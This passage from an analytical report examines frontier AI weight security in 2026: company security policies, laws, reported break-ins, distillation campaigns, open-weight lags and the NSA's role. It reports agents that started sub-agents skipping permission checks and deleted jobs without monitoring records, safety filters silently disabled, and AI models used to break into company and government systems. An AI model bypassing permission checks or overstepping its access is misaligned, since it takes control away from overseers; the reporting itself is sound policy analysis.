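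Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it rewrote the policy. Until then it had promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever its rivals did. It now separates what it will do regardless from what it thinks the whole industry should do. On its own, it will keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3. For the industry, it recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for two kinds of model:

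- models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons
- models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or that double the pace of AI progress

Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations "unilaterally". It argues that if careful companies paused to improve their safeguards, the least careful would set the pace. It would still delay development if it had clear evidence that it was well ahead with a model of the second kind, until it could argue strongly that it had contained the risk. It would also delay if it had strong evidence that all its competitors with such models were safe and it was not. Neither exception is likely to apply while several companies are closely matched and keep the details of their security secret.

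The timing is also a problem. Anthropic recommends SL4 once AI can take over its research, but secure buildings and chips take years to prepare. A company that waited for the threshold would be poorly protected when its models were most worth stealing. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that it had begun funding research into defences against the best-resourced attackers, which partly addresses this. In July it clarified that faster research due to AI would not count as crossing the threshold if it only offset a slowdown from other causes. Its models could therefore be doing a large share of its research before the recommendation applied.

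### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires stronger security controls once a model reaches "High" capability in hacking, biology or AI research. At the next threshold, "Critical", OpenAI must halt development until it has specified matching controls. In late 2026, the company rated both Astra models Critical in hacking. The framework does not use RAND's levels, so outsiders cannot easily compare its requirements with those of other companies.

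Google DeepMind uses the SL security levels and has dropped an earlier scale on which it once placed itself at level 0. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommends SL2 for models that could give serious help with cyberattacks, SL3 for models that greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. SL2 is a low standard for a model with strong hacking abilities because it doesn't account for threats from insiders.

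Like Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind allow themselves to do less if their rivals do less. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind wrote that whether it follows its framework may depend on whether others adopt similar rules.

A state that would be satisfied with any frontier model can steal the worst-guarded one, so one company's spending on security may only shift the theft to another company. This argument is weaker when one company is clearly ahead, because no other model is an equally good target. It also does not apply to algorithmic secrets that only one company has discovered.

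### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure, but it does not define "adequate". The European Commission can fine developers under the Act from August 2026.

Companies can show that they comply by following the Commission's July 2025 code of practice, which all three companies signed. Under the code, a developer sets a security goal that names the attackers it intends to stop, including non-state outsiders, insiders and any other attackers it should expect. Its defences must meet that goal. The code requires no particular RAND level, and it exempts any model less capable than one whose weights the public can already download. A developer must also report a serious breach, including the theft of weights, within five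 days of learning of it.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish how they secure unreleased model weights against theft and alteration, and to follow what they publish. California can seek up to $1 million for each violation. This makes a company's voluntary policy partly enforceable, but it also gives the company a reason to promise little. A company could comply fully by stating that its security plans don't cover nation-state attackers, even if such an attacker then stole its weights.

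California requires developers to report a theft of weights to the state only if the theft has led to death or bodily injury, and gives them 15 days to do so. A developer would not have to report that a foreign agency had copied a model and used it quietly for research. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, gives companies 72 hours to report safety incidents.

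In June 2026 Anthropic proposed that any unauthorised removal of weights should count as a critical safety incident, which would be a stricter rule than California's. The rule would make the public record of thefts more complete, but the record would still omit thefts that the developer had not noticed.

### Anthropic's account of its own defences

Anthropic published its second risk report on 14 August 2026, covering the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). In an appendix on weight security, Anthropic wrote that ASL-3 protections should stop criminal groups, activist hackers and corporate spies. It classed sophisticated insiders and state attackers who combine previously unknown flaws as "out of scope", and added that no frontier developer could stop such attackers.

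ai.rud.is lists ten controls from the appendix. They include limits on how fast data can leave, approval by two people for access to weights, a ban on unapproved programs, and hourly checks on the identity of staff with special privileges. Anthropic removed its caveats on six of the ten from the public version, without indicating which six. This is sensible if the caveats would help an attacker, but it means outsiders know only that most of the controls have some weakness.

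Some of these controls go beyond what many companies have. For example, RAND classes a hardware limit on outgoing data as an SL4 measure, although Anthropic's limit may not be enforced in hardware. But a company can have a few SL4 measures and still fall short of SL3.

Anthropic gave three reasons why its weights will become harder to protect:

- It keeps adding computers at different providers, some with better security than others.
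- AI is making attackers more capable faster than it can improve its defences.
- As it closes other ways of obtaining unrestricted use of its models, such as fake accounts and distillation, stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive.

The third reason means that better safeguards on a company's products increase the need for security around its weights.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in early April, around the time the company announced Mythos Preview, it decided that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. It put security ahead of other work, including research where necessary. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. Most teams had met the conditions for returning to their usual work by early summer.

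The slowdown is slight evidence against the fear that competition would prevent any company from slowing down for security. But it lasted only a few months and much of it affected products, while SL5 would impose lasting restrictions on research.

In 2026 Anthropic reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, though it gave no figures. Its computing clusters now block outgoing traffic by default. Anthropic had already planned in October 2024 to replace permanent high-level access to weights with temporary access. If some of the standing access removed in 2026 was to weights, that plan took at least a year and a half to carry out.

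### The reviews reported in December 2026

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to hackers working for China and other states. Faisal and Zougkalas (2026) report in *Σοβαρά κενά κυβερνοασφάλειας στα μοντέλα AI των OpenAI και Anthropic* that two people familiar with the results placed both companies at or just below security level 3 (SL3). None of the accounts gives a rating for Google. AI 2027 had forecast that the leading company would be at about SL3 by that month.

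Brianna Rosen, a former White House national security official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thought they could do much more and should be required to. Reuters could not verify the report.

Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. This is a serious limitation because an outsider can study a company's published policies and interview its former staff, but cannot test whether its controls work. The company may have defences that the reviewers did not know about, or faults that only an internal test would reveal, so the rating could be too low or too high.

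Anthropic's publications are nevertheless consistent with the rating. RAND's SL3 should stop insiders as well as criminal gangs, but ASL-3 leaves out sophisticated insiders, so a company could fully meet ASL-3 and still fall slightly short of SL3. Anthropic also agrees with its critics that its defences would not reliably stop a capable state, which is the most important point. They still disagree about whether the company can stop well-resourced criminals and its own employees.

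Rosen's remedies resemble those in the SL5 studies. Mehta (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that Rosen thought companies should isolate their systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and let fewer employees see sensitive information. Rosen acknowledged that these measures could slow model development, and thought the companies needed classified threat assessments and expertise from the government.

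The reviews came out the same week as news that AI companies had discovered weaknesses in widely used encryption. A thief could steal those findings by copying a short written description, and a weight-security rating does not measure how well a company protects such information.

### Break-ins and insider cases

The known cases give some idea of what attackers can reach inside an AI company, though none involved the confirmed theft of closed weights.

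| Date | Company | Who | What they reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | Google | An engineer, since convicted | Files on AI chips and data-centre software |
| Early 2023 | OpenAI | A hacker | Staff discussions of AI designs |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Contractors at outside suppliers | Use of models, including Mythos Preview |
| September 2026, when reported | OpenAI | Hacktron, a security firm | An internal code repository |
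| October 2026, when reported | Anthropic | Cathedral, a security start-up | Salary records and internal messages |
| October 2026, date of arrest | OpenAI | An engineer, who denies the charge | Allegedly, talk in an executive meeting room |

The Google case is the clearest example of espionage. In March 2024, US prosecutors charged a software engineer with stealing trade secrets while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. The indictment alleged that he began copying confidential files in May 2022 and took more than 500. Google did not discover the copying until December 2023. A jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. He had taken designs for the systems used to train models, which would help someone build a rival data centre but would not give them a working model.

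The New York Times revealed the 2023 break-in at OpenAI more than a year later, in *A Hacker Stole OpenAI Secrets, Raising Fears That China Could, Too* (2024). The intruder read an online forum where employees discussed their work, but did not get into the systems where the company builds its models. OpenAI told its staff and board, but not the public or the FBI. It believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, and no customer data had been taken. The case fits RAND's view that secrets are easier to lose than model weights.

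In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic got hold of a key to Anthropic's models, which gave them access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic ended the access within 90 minutes of learning of it, and that the contractors had not reached any weights or customer data. If they had copied the weights, Anthropic could not have stopped them from using the model.

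Three researchers at Hacktron, a small Indian firm, broke into OpenAI with help from Claude, reaching the code repository in under 72 hours and spending less than $3,000 on AI use (CBS News, *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*, 2026). That sum is well within the $10,000 budget of RAND's second-lowest grade of attacker, although it excludes the researchers' own time and skill. According to Rao (2026), in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*, the attack was part of a bug-hunting programme, so the researchers intended to report a flaw rather than steal anything.

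An internal code repository can contain algorithmic secrets, so the break-in is better evidence of how well OpenAI protects those secrets than of how well it protects its weights. A company can keep the two on separate systems, but an intruder who reads internal code may also learn how other systems work, including those that hold weights. A spy would have had good reason to continue into those systems.

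Cathedral's AI agents got into Anthropic's business systems through another company's software in under 12 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026). Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but not weights, source code or conversations with Claude. It accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger and breaking the rules of its bug-hunting programme. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards.

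Stolen salary records and private messages could still help someone steal weights later. A spy agency could use them to find out which employees have access to the models and which might accept a bribe.

In the latest insider case, US authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October 2026 on suspicion of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026). The engineer pleaded not guilty and has not yet been tried. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights. In 2024, Anthropic's planned defences already included regular searches for surveillance equipment, as well as fake model weights to attract thieves.

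These cases are not a representative sample. Security researchers publish their successes because they want recognition and customers, and companies rarely announce failed attacks. The cases show that small teams using AI can break into frontier developers' systems cheaply, but not how often such teams fail or how much further a state could go.

### No confirmed theft of closed weights

As of 5 December 2026, no frontier developer is known to have confirmed the theft of its closed weights. Press accounts of the December reviews describe such a theft as a danger but cite no case. The two leaks that RAND counted were different because the weights had already left the developer. Meta had given its 2023 model to approved researchers, and Mistral blamed its leak on an employee of a customer with early access.

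The lack of a public case is little reassurance, because victims do not reliably notice thefts or announce them. Google took about a year and a half to discover that an engineer was copying documents. OpenAI noticed the 2023 break-in but did not announce it. A government that discovered a theft might also keep it secret, to protect its sources or to watch what the thief did next.

A failure described in Anthropic's August risk report shows how a company can miss things in its own systems. An employee whose use of AI was neither logged nor monitored gave an agent a task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted many jobs. Anthropic found out because of the deletion, and had no monitoring record to confirm why it happened. An agent that had copied files instead of deleting jobs would have left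 less obvious damage.

The Next Web reports that in the other case, Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. The setting that disabled the filters also stopped them from recording what they would have caught. Neither failure involved weights, but both show that an important control can be missing without anyone noticing.

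A simple calculation shows how little the silence tells us. Let *p* be the chance that a theft has happened, judged before considering the lack of public cases, and *d* the chance that a theft would be public by now. Given that nothing is public, the chance of a theft becomes

*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

Suppose the probability of a theft, *p*, is 30 per cent before considering the lack of public reports. If victims detect half of all thefts and 40 per cent of those become public, the chance that a theft becomes public, *d*, is 20 per cent, and the lack of reports lowers the probability of a theft only to about 26 per cent. If *d* were 80 per cent, the probability would fall to about 8 per cent. These inputs are illustrations, not estimates, but the lower value of *d* seems closer to the truth for thefts by a careful spy agency.

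The lack of public reports of stolen frontier models is stronger evidence that criminals haven't taken one than that intelligence agencies haven't. A gang that stole a model would probably try to sell it, demand a ransom or rent out access, any of which would make the theft more likely to become known. An agency that wanted the model for its own hackers and researchers would have no reason to tell anyone.

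## Distillation, open-weight models and what stolen weights would be worth

People can get some of a closed model's abilities without breaking into the company that made it. They can distil the model by training another model on its answers to a customer's queries, or wait until another company releases an open-weight model that is about as good. The better these alternatives are, the less a stolen copy of the weights is worth.

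### How distillation works

The model that answers the questions is called the teacher, and the imitator's own model is the student. The imitator keeps the good answers and trains the student on them. For each question *x* with answer *y*, training reduces the quantity

−log *q*(*y* | *x*)

where *q* is the probability that the student would give that answer. The quantity shrinks as the probability rises, so the student gradually comes to answer as the teacher did, including on questions that resemble the ones in the set.

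A thief could use stolen weights to train a student model more efficiently than a customer could, because the weights give the teacher's probability for every possible next word, while a customer usually sees only the chosen word. A student model also learns less from final answers than from the reasoning behind them, which is why developers hide much of their models' reasoning and imitators try to obtain it.

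Distillation copies a model incompletely. The student learns little about subjects the imitator did not ask the teacher about, and imitation alone is unlikely to take it far beyond the teacher. The teacher's answers do not reveal its architecture or how its developer trained it. The student learns the teacher's refusals only if the imitator leaves them in the training data. Distillation also requires querying the teacher, which outsiders cannot do if a company uses the model only internally.

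### What the companies disclosed

In February 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each reported that outsiders had tried to distil their models. According to Lawfare, Anthropic attributed 16 million exchanges with Claude to Chinese developers using 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and Google described one attack of 100,000 queries. Axios reported in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic blamed companies including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax.

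Sixteen million exchanges would not cost much. Prices in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) imply about $20 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 5.5, a leading model of autumn 2026. If each answer ran to 1,000 tokens, the exchanges would cost about $320,000. Answers ten times as long would cost $3.2 million, a small fraction of the $78 million that GPT-4 reportedly cost to train. The imitator would also have to pay for the computers and engineers needed to train its own model.

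The White House made a similar accusation in a memo that April, and the Chinese embassy called it "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. In written testimony to a US House committee in April 2026, Mahmood described R1, DeepSeek's January 2025 model, as the product of the first highly publicised distillation attack. If that is right, R1 is weaker evidence that methods spread through published research.

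### The advisory of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The agencies alleged that the companies had extracted billions of tokens in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024 (SecureWorld, *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

| Company | American models it allegedly targeted | What it allegedly wanted to build or improve |
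|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Claude, GPT, Gemini, Grok | V3 and R1, including reasoning, legal work and agents |
| Moonshot AI | Claude, GPT, Gemini | Kimi K2 and K3, including software engineering and mathematics |
| Alibaba | Claude, GPT-5 | Qwen's customer service and agents |
| MiniMax | Claude, Gemini | M2 |
| StepFun | Claude, GPT-5 variants | Step 4's coding and agents |
| Z.ai | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 | Step-by-step reasoning |

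The agencies based their case largely on patterns of use. They described groups of accounts with similar registration and payment details, and thousands to millions of queries on a single topic. They also reported that MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. These patterns are good evidence of organised copying, though the public cannot examine the records behind them.

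The agencies' claim about how much the copying mattered is harder to accept. According to CyberScoop, they wrote that distillation campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. The number of queries does not show how much the answers contributed to a finished model's ability. Nearly all the models that DeepSeek allegedly targeted came out after the original V3 and R1, starting with Claude 3.7 in February 2025. Only the older GPT-4 variants could have contributed to those two releases, although later versions may have used the rest.

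The release dates also limit how much Kimi K3 could have gained from Claude Fable 5, one of its alleged teacher models. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and K3 was out by late July, so Moonshot had less than seven weeks to collect Fable 5's answers and train on them, which is too short to build a model but may be long enough to improve a nearly finished one.

The agencies also called DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training V3 misleading because it left out the cost of distilled data, though SecureWorld notes that they gave no estimate of their own. The agencies thought the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns but presented no direct evidence that it had directed them. Commercial copying that a government tolerates is different from the state espionage that Aschenbrenner and Dean forecast.

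China's foreign ministry urged the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" and credited Chinese progress to self-reliance (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). Moonshot had earlier replied more specifically, attributing K3's improvement to original work on its architecture and denying that K3 was a distilled copy of existing models, according to an article on the Chinese news site ifeng (佘, 2026, *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*). Both sides could be partly right, since a company can design its own architecture and still train on a rival's answers.

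The agencies advised developers to give suspected imitators worse answers without telling them. This could spoil a student model's training data, but SecureWorld warns that developers may mistake legitimate heavy users for imitators.

### How far open-weight models lag behind

All six companies have released open-weight models, so the lag of open models behind closed ones shows roughly how long an attacker would have to wait for a free alternative to stolen weights. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured it on an index of general ability. If the best open model scores *s*, then

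lag = today − the first day a closed model on public sale scored at least *s*

On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best closed model by then, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

Under this definition, the lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. It was only 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. The lag also depends heavily on a few Chinese companies, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

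In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry compared open and closed models' scores on Epoch AI's combined index of hacking tests. In October 2026 the best open model on that index was Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, that lag means the best closed models' hacking horizon was about 2.4 to 2.8 times as long as GLM-5.3's.

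Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also tracks general ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates the lag in hacking by matching open models with closed ones that performed similarly.

| Source | Period or date | Ability | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
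| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | General | 3 months |
| AISI | Most of 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The lag has usually been longer for hacking, but comparing Raschka's three months with Barry's six to seven exaggerates the difference, because Barry's figure predates Kimi K3.1 Pro. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the two models did about equally well on three new ranges. Mythos 5 dates from June, so the lag was about five months when Kimi's weights came out.

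One official test found the opposite pattern. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 to be similar to GPT-5.2 (released in December 2025) in general ability, but similar to Claude Opus 4.6 (released in February 2026) in hacking. By that comparison, GLM-5.2 was two months closer to the frontier in hacking than in general ability.

The measured gap between open and closed models can depend more on the choice of test than on the subject tested. *How far behind are open models?* compared the two on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on the nine public ones, but eight to ten months on the eight private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so private tests probably better predict performance on unfamiliar work. Distillation might widen the difference between public and private results if imitators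 collect answers to benchmark-like questions, but the comparison did not separate distilled models from others.

### The case for defending everyone instead

Keeping a closed model out of the wrong hands may achieve little if an open-weight model will soon match it. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, a Lawfare newsletter, Uren (2026) called trying to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". Uren thought governments should prepare for everyone being able to run a model like Mythos 5 on a desktop computer, and concentrate on securing public and private systems.

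Uren's main example was a hacker in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with help from Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The hacker had little skill and made basic mistakes, yet the two models flagged only ten breaches of their usage rules in more than 1,000 sessions. Uren argued that legitimate security work and crime often look the same unless you know the user's intent, and that by then the hacker could have done as well with a small open model.

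*What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) reached a similar conclusion despite assuming a historical lag of six months to a year. Sophisticated users can already use open models that are good enough for many attacks, so Rescorla thought policy had to address the harm that follows from misuse. Later evidence supports this. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the fixes, for about $1,000 each. Protecting Anthropic's or OpenAI's weights would not prevent such attacks.

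Uren and Rescorla's argument about restrictions and safeguards also applies to the theft of weights by ordinary criminals. A gang gains little from an expensive break-in if it can download a model that refuses almost nothing, as attackers using Artex have done. In a test by the non-profit SaferAI, GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A stolen closed model would therefore give such a gang extra capability for several months, but little extra freedom from refusals.

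The argument is weaker for the most difficult attacks. Uren conceded in June that open models could not yet run fully automated campaigns. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 both failed to complete AISI's hardest range in December, whereas OpenAI's Astra models had beaten Zero Energy. It will also be some time before the largest models can run on a desktop computer. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the frontier within a year, which is a longer lag than for open-weight models that need a data centre.

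### The case that a few months matter

A head start of a few months can give defenders time to fix software before attackers have equally good tools. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used this argument to defend Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. GLM-5.3, which could also build complete attacks by itself, arrived about five months later, and by then Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. If someone had stolen Mythos Preview in April and shared it with attackers, defenders would have lost that head start.

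Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells closed models. The number of flaws found also overstates the benefit, since a flaw stays dangerous until users install a fix. But if AI currently favours attackers, which is Rescorla's own view, the delay is more valuable because defenders need time to catch up. Guarding weights and securing everyone's systems therefore complement each other, although they compete for money and skilled staff.

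For a state trying to build better AI, the value of a lead depends on how much AI speeds up research. Dean forecast a fivefold speed-up for April 2027 and a 25-fold speed-up for August 2027. A three-month lead would equal 15 months of unaided progress at the first rate and more than six years at the second, which could be enough to decide a race. The three-month lead would itself shrink, however, if followers could use open models to speed up their own research nearly as much.

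Published lags also leave out the companies' best unreleased models. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If a company keeps a model private for four months and an open model matches it three months after its release, a thief who stole it the day it was finished would gain seven months. For the first four of those months, the thief would have a model that nobody could reach through fraudulent accounts.

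### Evidence that would separate the two views

The companies' efforts to stop distillation have created a rough natural experiment. If Chinese developers depend on answers from American models, their own models should fall further behind when those answers become harder to get. 佘 points out that Kimi K3.1 Pro improved on K3 even though Anthropic and others had strengthened their defences. On Raschka's index, Moonshot's lag at release fell from 95 days for K3 to 64 for K3.1 Pro. This is evidence against the strongest claims about distillation, but it isn't conclusive, because Moonshot could have used answers it already had or found ways past the new defences. The evidence would be much stronger if the lag stayed short for another year.

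Private tests could show whether distilled models are as capable as they appear. Researchers would need to write new tasks after the models were released, then use them to compare models with and without known distillation. If the distilled models did much worse, that would support the view that copies fall short. A small gap would suggest that an attacker loses little by using an open model.

Developers could show how far their unreleased models are ahead of released ones by publishing, some months later, the date each internal model first reached a given score. They could also report how much their models speed up research. A theft would save a rival little time if internal models are only weeks ahead and the speed-up is modest, but even a one-off theft could be very valuable if the lead is long and the speed-up large.

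The most useful evidence would come from what happens when an open model first reaches a new level of hacking ability. A surge in harm soon afterwards, against software that defenders had been fixing before then, would show that delay is valuable. If attackers mostly kept exploiting old, unfixed weaknesses, as the NCSC found in autumn 2026, better basic security would matter more. Researchers would have to allow for tools such as Artex, which can cause a surge without any new model.

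### What this means for the scenarios

In AI 2027, the fictional Chinese company DeepCent is about six months behind its leading American rival in early 2027, despite years of stealing secrets. The best real Chinese models were closer than that to the best American models on general tests in late 2026, without any confirmed theft of closed weights. Some of the catching up that the scenarios expected from espionage may therefore have come from distillation through customer accounts, and some from Chinese companies' own research.

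Despite these alternatives, DeepCent still has reason to steal Agent-2 in AI 2027, because OpenBrain keeps the model for its own use and DeepCent cannot distil it. Distillation greatly reduces the value of stealing a model only if outsiders can query it.

The incentive to steal weights could rise even if the published lag stays at three months. China has less reason to risk a theft while its companies can learn from the best American models soon after release. It would have more reason if American developers blocked distillation effectively, or if they stopped selling their strongest models and used them for research instead.

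## What intelligence agencies were expected to do and have done

Intelligence agencies can steal other countries' frontier AI models and research, help companies at home keep foreign spies out, and have a say in which models are too dangerous to release. One agency may do all three. The NSA spies on foreign networks, breaks codes and advises Americans on security, and in 2026 it took a leading part in testing AI models. The forecasters wrote mainly about theft and protection, but by December 2026 the public argument was mostly about the NSA's role in judging models.

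### Protection before a theft, or after it

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner argued that companies could protect themselves much better against ordinary economic espionage, but could not hold off China if China made AI its first priority. He thought only the government could vet staff thoroughly enough, threaten leakers with prison and guard data centres like military bases. He also argued that only the NSA and similar agencies knew from their own work how states attack. He wanted the NSA, or similar testers, to test the companies' defences continually by attacking them.

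His estimate that government help could cut China's chance of success to below 10 percent is central to this case, but he attributed it to an unnamed security expert and gave no calculation. He also conceded that the government's security record was imperfect. His list of successful state operations includes the theft of 22 million security-clearance files from the US government. Such files help a foreign agency decide whom to recruit or blackmail, and extending clearances to AI researchers would create more of these files.

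Aschenbrenner expected the government to impose strict security eventually, even if it waited until superintelligence was close. He thought imposing it suddenly would slow research much more than preparing gradually would.

AI 2027 describes roughly the late response he feared. In Dean's timetable, the US government learns of the Chinese theft within a month and then spends about a year bringing the leading company to level 5. This protects later models but cannot recover the stolen one. Dean thought China would reach level 5 a few months before the US, because it would have merged its AI companies in 2026 and would be more afraid of cyberattacks. Kokotajlo's team had seen no such merger by August 2026, so China may not have this head start. The security professionals polled at FAR.Labs also doubted that the US government would notice a theft, or respond to one, as quickly as in the scenario.

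Neither Aschenbrenner's security proposals nor Dean's timetable includes an intelligence agency examining models before release. Aschenbrenner wanted NSA testers to check whether an intruder could reach a model, rather than what the model could do to others.

### The public record up to October 2026

The NSA's work with AI companies began with protection. It opened an AI Security Center in 2023, and Congress has since told the agency to use the centre to develop strategies for defending advanced AI against theft. This duty is advisory and doesn't give the NSA power to block a model's release.

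In June 2026 Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, said Claude Mythos had broken into almost all of the NSA's classified systems. Warner can attend classified briefings, so his remark deserves some weight. If it is literally true, the NSA, which should teach AI companies to keep out spies, failed to protect its own systems from a model built by one of those companies.

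There are good reasons to doubt the most alarming reading of Warner's account. Governments keep classified networks apart from the internet, so somebody probably connected the model to them for a test. Near-total success is also surprising because Mythos Preview took over AISI's weakly defended network in only 3 of 10 attempts that April. "Broken into" could mean anything from opening one restricted file to controlling a whole network. A model might achieve what Warner described if it started with an employee's access and nobody responded to alarms, but that wouldn't show that a foreign spy could do it from outside. It would still point to a risk from insiders, since a recruited employee starts with the same access.

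By late August the NSA was taking a key role in the government's new voluntary testing programme, according to *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Its deputy director did not say which companies were taking part. In September the agency returned to its protective role, joining the FBI and CISA in accusing six Chinese companies of distillation.

On 4 October President Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". The group coordinates federal work on AI and reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), an Associated Press report published by Fortune. Its members include the head of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the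 government's personnel office. It must also consult consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies, so its remit is much wider than espionage.

The week before, the heads of leading AI companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House under which they would largely police themselves. Two weeks after Clayton's appointment, Gold (2026) reported in *The national intelligence chief steering AI* that the task force was concentrating on using existing law to make companies behave responsibly. Clayton had received mostly positive reviews in Washington by then. But Clayton, who coordinates AI policy, also oversees the US intelligence agencies, including the NSA, which have their own uses for powerful models.

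### Reports of a secret review

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported on 6 December that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down. VandeHei, a co-founder of Axios, compared the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime" and wrote that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models".

The article names no source for these claims and gives no model, company, date or reason. Constantin (2026) repeated them the same day in *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* without verifying them, so they still rest on one report.

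The NSA almost certainly reviews some unreleased models, because its deputy director had publicly asked for access and it has a role in the testing programme. A review could also plausibly delay a release now and then. The claimed rejections have the least support, because both the testing programme and the accord are voluntary and VandeHei cites no law that would let officials forbid a release. Perhaps officials objected and the companies gave way because they wanted government contracts or hoped to avoid stricter rules. "Pulled back" could also describe a company that changed its own plans after a discussion.

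VandeHei also attributes the rejections to the administration, not specifically to the NSA. The agency may have given technical advice while someone else made the decision.

### The companies' private warnings

The clearest case of the NSA acting as a judge concerns encryption, which protects bank logins, private messages and much of the world's infrastructure. Encryption works because reading a message without the key requires solving a mathematical problem that seems to take impossibly long to solve. Usually nobody can prove that no shortcut exists, so cryptographers trust a method because many people have tried to break it and failed.

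For years the main worry was that quantum computers would solve some of these problems quickly. NIST, the US standards agency, therefore approved "post-quantum" methods, which use different mathematics. In 2026, AI revealed weaknesses in some of the older methods before a suitable quantum computer existed.

According to VandeHei, private talks began in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

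Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed the most important part of this in a joint statement on 5 December. While testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and they had promptly told the US government. The statement does not mention Google, and the companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

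"Enough computing power" could mean one large data centre or far more computers than exist. A weakness makes an attack easier, but the attack may still be impractical. If breaking a code would take a billion years, a discovery that made it a million times faster would still leave a thousand years of work. Without the details, outsiders cannot tell how close the companies came.

### The request to pause

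The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to halt their cryptography research. Further work would go to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). The newspaper cited unnamed people familiar with the matter.

Reuters then reported, citing two unnamed people, that Google had also paused. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), which carries the Reuters report, says Google's work nearly stopped in November. One of the two people said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October.

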